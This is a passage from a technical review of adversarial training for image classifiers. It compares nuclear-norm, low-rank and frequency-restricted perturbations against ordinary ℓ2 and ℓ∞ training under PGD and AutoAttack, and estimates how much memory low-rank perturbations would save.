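| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 90.0% | 33.3% | 11.5% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 81.3% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 58.4% | 65.1% |

The nuclear-trained model was the most robust to nuclear-norm attacks, with about two and a half times the accuracy of the ℓ2-trained model at radius 1.5. Its accuracy was 12 points below the best model's against ℓ2 attacks and 15 points below against ℓ∞ attacks, so Kazemi and colleagues seem generous in calling its performance on them competitive. The model also had the lowest clean accuracy.

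The training budgets were very different, so the comparison doesn't show that low-rank perturbations are better to train on. If the nuclear radius of 1.5 applies to each colour channel separately, it allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.6, about five times the budget of the ℓ2-trained model. A model trained on ℓ2 perturbations of that size might resist the nuclear attack at least as well, although its clean accuracy would probably fall too.

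Weak attacks may also have overstated the nuclear-trained model's robustness. Under ten-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1, it had the best accuracy of the three models, at 47.9%, compared with about 41% for the others. Under the stronger AutoAttack with the same budget, its accuracy was 19 points lower, at 28.9%, while the ℓ2-trained model's was 8 points lower, at 33.4%. The nuclear-norm results rely on a ten-step Frank–Wolfe attack, so a more thorough search within the same nuclear-norm limit might also reduce the model's lead against nuclear-norm attacks.

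On MNIST, training on ℓ∞ perturbations protected better against the nuclear-norm attack than nuclear-norm training did. Under attack at radius 3, a small network trained at that radius kept 77.5% accuracy, while the same network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 kept 86.0%. For a larger network, the figures were 83.2% and 93.7%. Training the larger network at a nuclear radius of 1.5 instead raised its accuracy to 90.6%, still below that of the ℓ∞-trained model.

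The budget sizes may explain part of this. An evenly spread rank-one perturbation with nuclear norm 3 changes each pixel of an MNIST image by 3/28, or about 0.11, well within the ℓ∞ training budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, an evenly spread perturbation at radius 1.5 changes each pixel value by about 12/255, outside the ℓ∞ training budget of 8/255. Actual nuclear-norm perturbations are less even, so the two budgets overlap only partly.

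Nuclear-norm training protected much less against ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training did against nuclear-norm attacks. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the nuclear-trained MNIST models kept between 23% and 56% accuracy, compared with 94% and 97% for the ℓ∞-trained ones.

### Recent frequency-aware training

Huang and colleagues provide a current benchmark for adversarial training without rank or frequency restrictions. Their best models, trained on ℓ∞ perturbations with extra images from a generative model, reached 72.03% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 56.42% on ImageNet at 4/255. They also trained the classifiers to match the generative model's internal features, which emphasise low-frequency structure. This raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on ImageNet. The gains can't be attributed to frequency alone, because those features differ from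 a classifier's in other ways. There seem to be no comparable AutoAttack results for models trained only on low-rank or band-limited perturbations.

Xie and colleagues use frequency to defend one network against several types of attack. Their method, TaFD, trains on complete ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations and on colour changes, which are mostly low-frequency. It groups the attacks by their spectra, and a small classifier predicts which group an image belongs to. The network then processes the image with filters and weights specific to that group.

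On CIFAR-100, they compared accuracy under AutoPGD, one of the component attacks in AutoAttack, and under a colour attack called ACE:

| Training | AutoPGD, ℓ∞ | ACE colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ perturbations only | 25.5% | not stated |
| RAMP, joint training | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG, joint training | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

TaFD gives a better balance than the other joint methods, but it has only about half the ℓ∞ robustness of the model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations alone. Splitting the network by frequency evidently reduces the conflict between the two kinds of protection without removing it. Xie and colleagues ran AutoPGD for 100 steps but did not use the full AutoAttack, which includes a component that needs no gradients. That component would provide an independent check, because the choice of group blocks gradients and AutoPGD has to use an approximation.

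Restricting the spatial frequencies a model uses, instead of those an attacker may change, has also had mixed results. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that the benefit depends on which frequencies carry the useful information in the images and on which existing defence the restriction is combined with.

A good way to test a model trained on restricted perturbations is to attack it without the restriction. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) does this for a spatial restriction. Its training method protects the important parts of each image from perturbation, but at test time AutoAttack can change any pixel, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The same test would suit models trained on low-rank or low-frequency perturbations.

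### The case for low-rank training

Savostianova and colleagues recommend LoRa-PGD for adversarial training, and Liu and colleagues argue that low-rank perturbations would make adversarial training more efficient, but both groups leave the experiments to future research. Savostianova's thesis favours such training, but no published study seems to have used AutoAttack to compare it with ordinary adversarial training.

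The attack experiments don't suggest that low-rank adversarial training would have an advantage over full-rank training. LoRa-PGD was slightly weaker than PGD against robust models at equal ℓ2 norm, and no faster. Training with a weaker attack can sometimes preserve more clean accuracy, but so can training with a smaller perturbation budget. To show that the rank limit itself helps, researchers would need to compare low-rank and full-rank training at several budgets and see whether low-rank training gives higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

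### How much memory low-rank perturbations save

The main practical argument for low-rank training is memory. Two thin factors take r(N + M) numbers per channel instead of NM, which for a square channel saves space only below half rank. Savostianova and colleagues measured the storage for CIFAR-10 perturbations:

| Perturbation | Rank | Numbers per channel | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRa-PGD, 10% | 3 | 192 | 2,254 KB |
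| LoRa-PGD, 20% | 6 | 384 | 4,504 KB |
| LoRa-PGD, 30% | 10 | 640 | 7,504 KB |
| LoRa-PGD, 40% | 13 | 832 | 9,754 KB |
| LoRa-PGD, 50% | 16 | 1,024 | 12,002 KB |
| PGD | up to 32 | 1,024 | 12,002 KB |

The storage measurements reportedly cover 5,000 images, but the figures fit 1,000. At four bytes per number, 1,000 full perturbations take 12,000 KB and 5,000 would take 60,000 KB. The error doesn't affect the ratios, so a relative rank of 10% still saves about four-fifths of the storage.

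Liu and colleagues estimate that, for a batch of B images with m×n pixels and c channels, storing the perturbations during training takes 3Bmnc numbers, which rank-r factors would reduce to 3B(m + n)rc. The factor of three matches their account of Adam, an optimiser that stores two running averages for every number it updates. Plain PGD stores no such averages, only the current perturbation and, briefly, its gradient, so the estimate overstates the possible saving.

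The network's own intermediate results usually take far more memory than the perturbations, because training must keep the output of most layers until it has computed the gradients. ResNet-50's first layer alone turns the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image into 802,816 values. For a batch of 256 images at four bytes per value, that layer's output takes about 820 MB, and the outputs of dozens of other layers also need storage. By the formula of Liu and colleagues, reducing the perturbations to 10% relative rank would save about 370 MB, or about 120 MB without Adam's averages.

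Liu and colleagues expect the memory saving to matter most for large batches and high-resolution inputs. But in a convolutional network, the intermediate results also grow in proportion to the batch size and the number of pixels, so the perturbations' share of total memory stays about the same.

A typical implementation would save even less. The network needs the complete perturbed image as input, so the attack must multiply the factors together at every step. Backpropagation then produces a full-size pixel gradient, which the attack uses to compute the gradients of the factors. The factors reduce the memory needed between steps, but not the size of these temporary arrays.

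The saving is more useful for perturbations that researchers compute in advance and keep. Storing one for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 770 GB at full rank and 150 GB at 10% relative rank. Perturbations limited to the lowest 28×28 frequencies would need only 2,352 numbers per image, or 12 GB in total. A single-step ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by the same amount needs only one bit per value to store the sign, or 24 GB for the whole set, even if it has full rank.

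Savostianova and colleagues suggest precomputing attacks for adversarial training, but fixed perturbations are a poor substitute for ones recomputed against the current model. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on ten stored universal perturbations, it gained little protection against a newly computed one. Stored perturbations could serve better as starting points. A training method could save each image's latest perturbation and refine it the next time the image comes up, which might reduce the number of attack steps. Compact storage would also help researchers share fixed sets of adversarial images for testing models, or send perturbations from machines that compute attacks to machines that train models.
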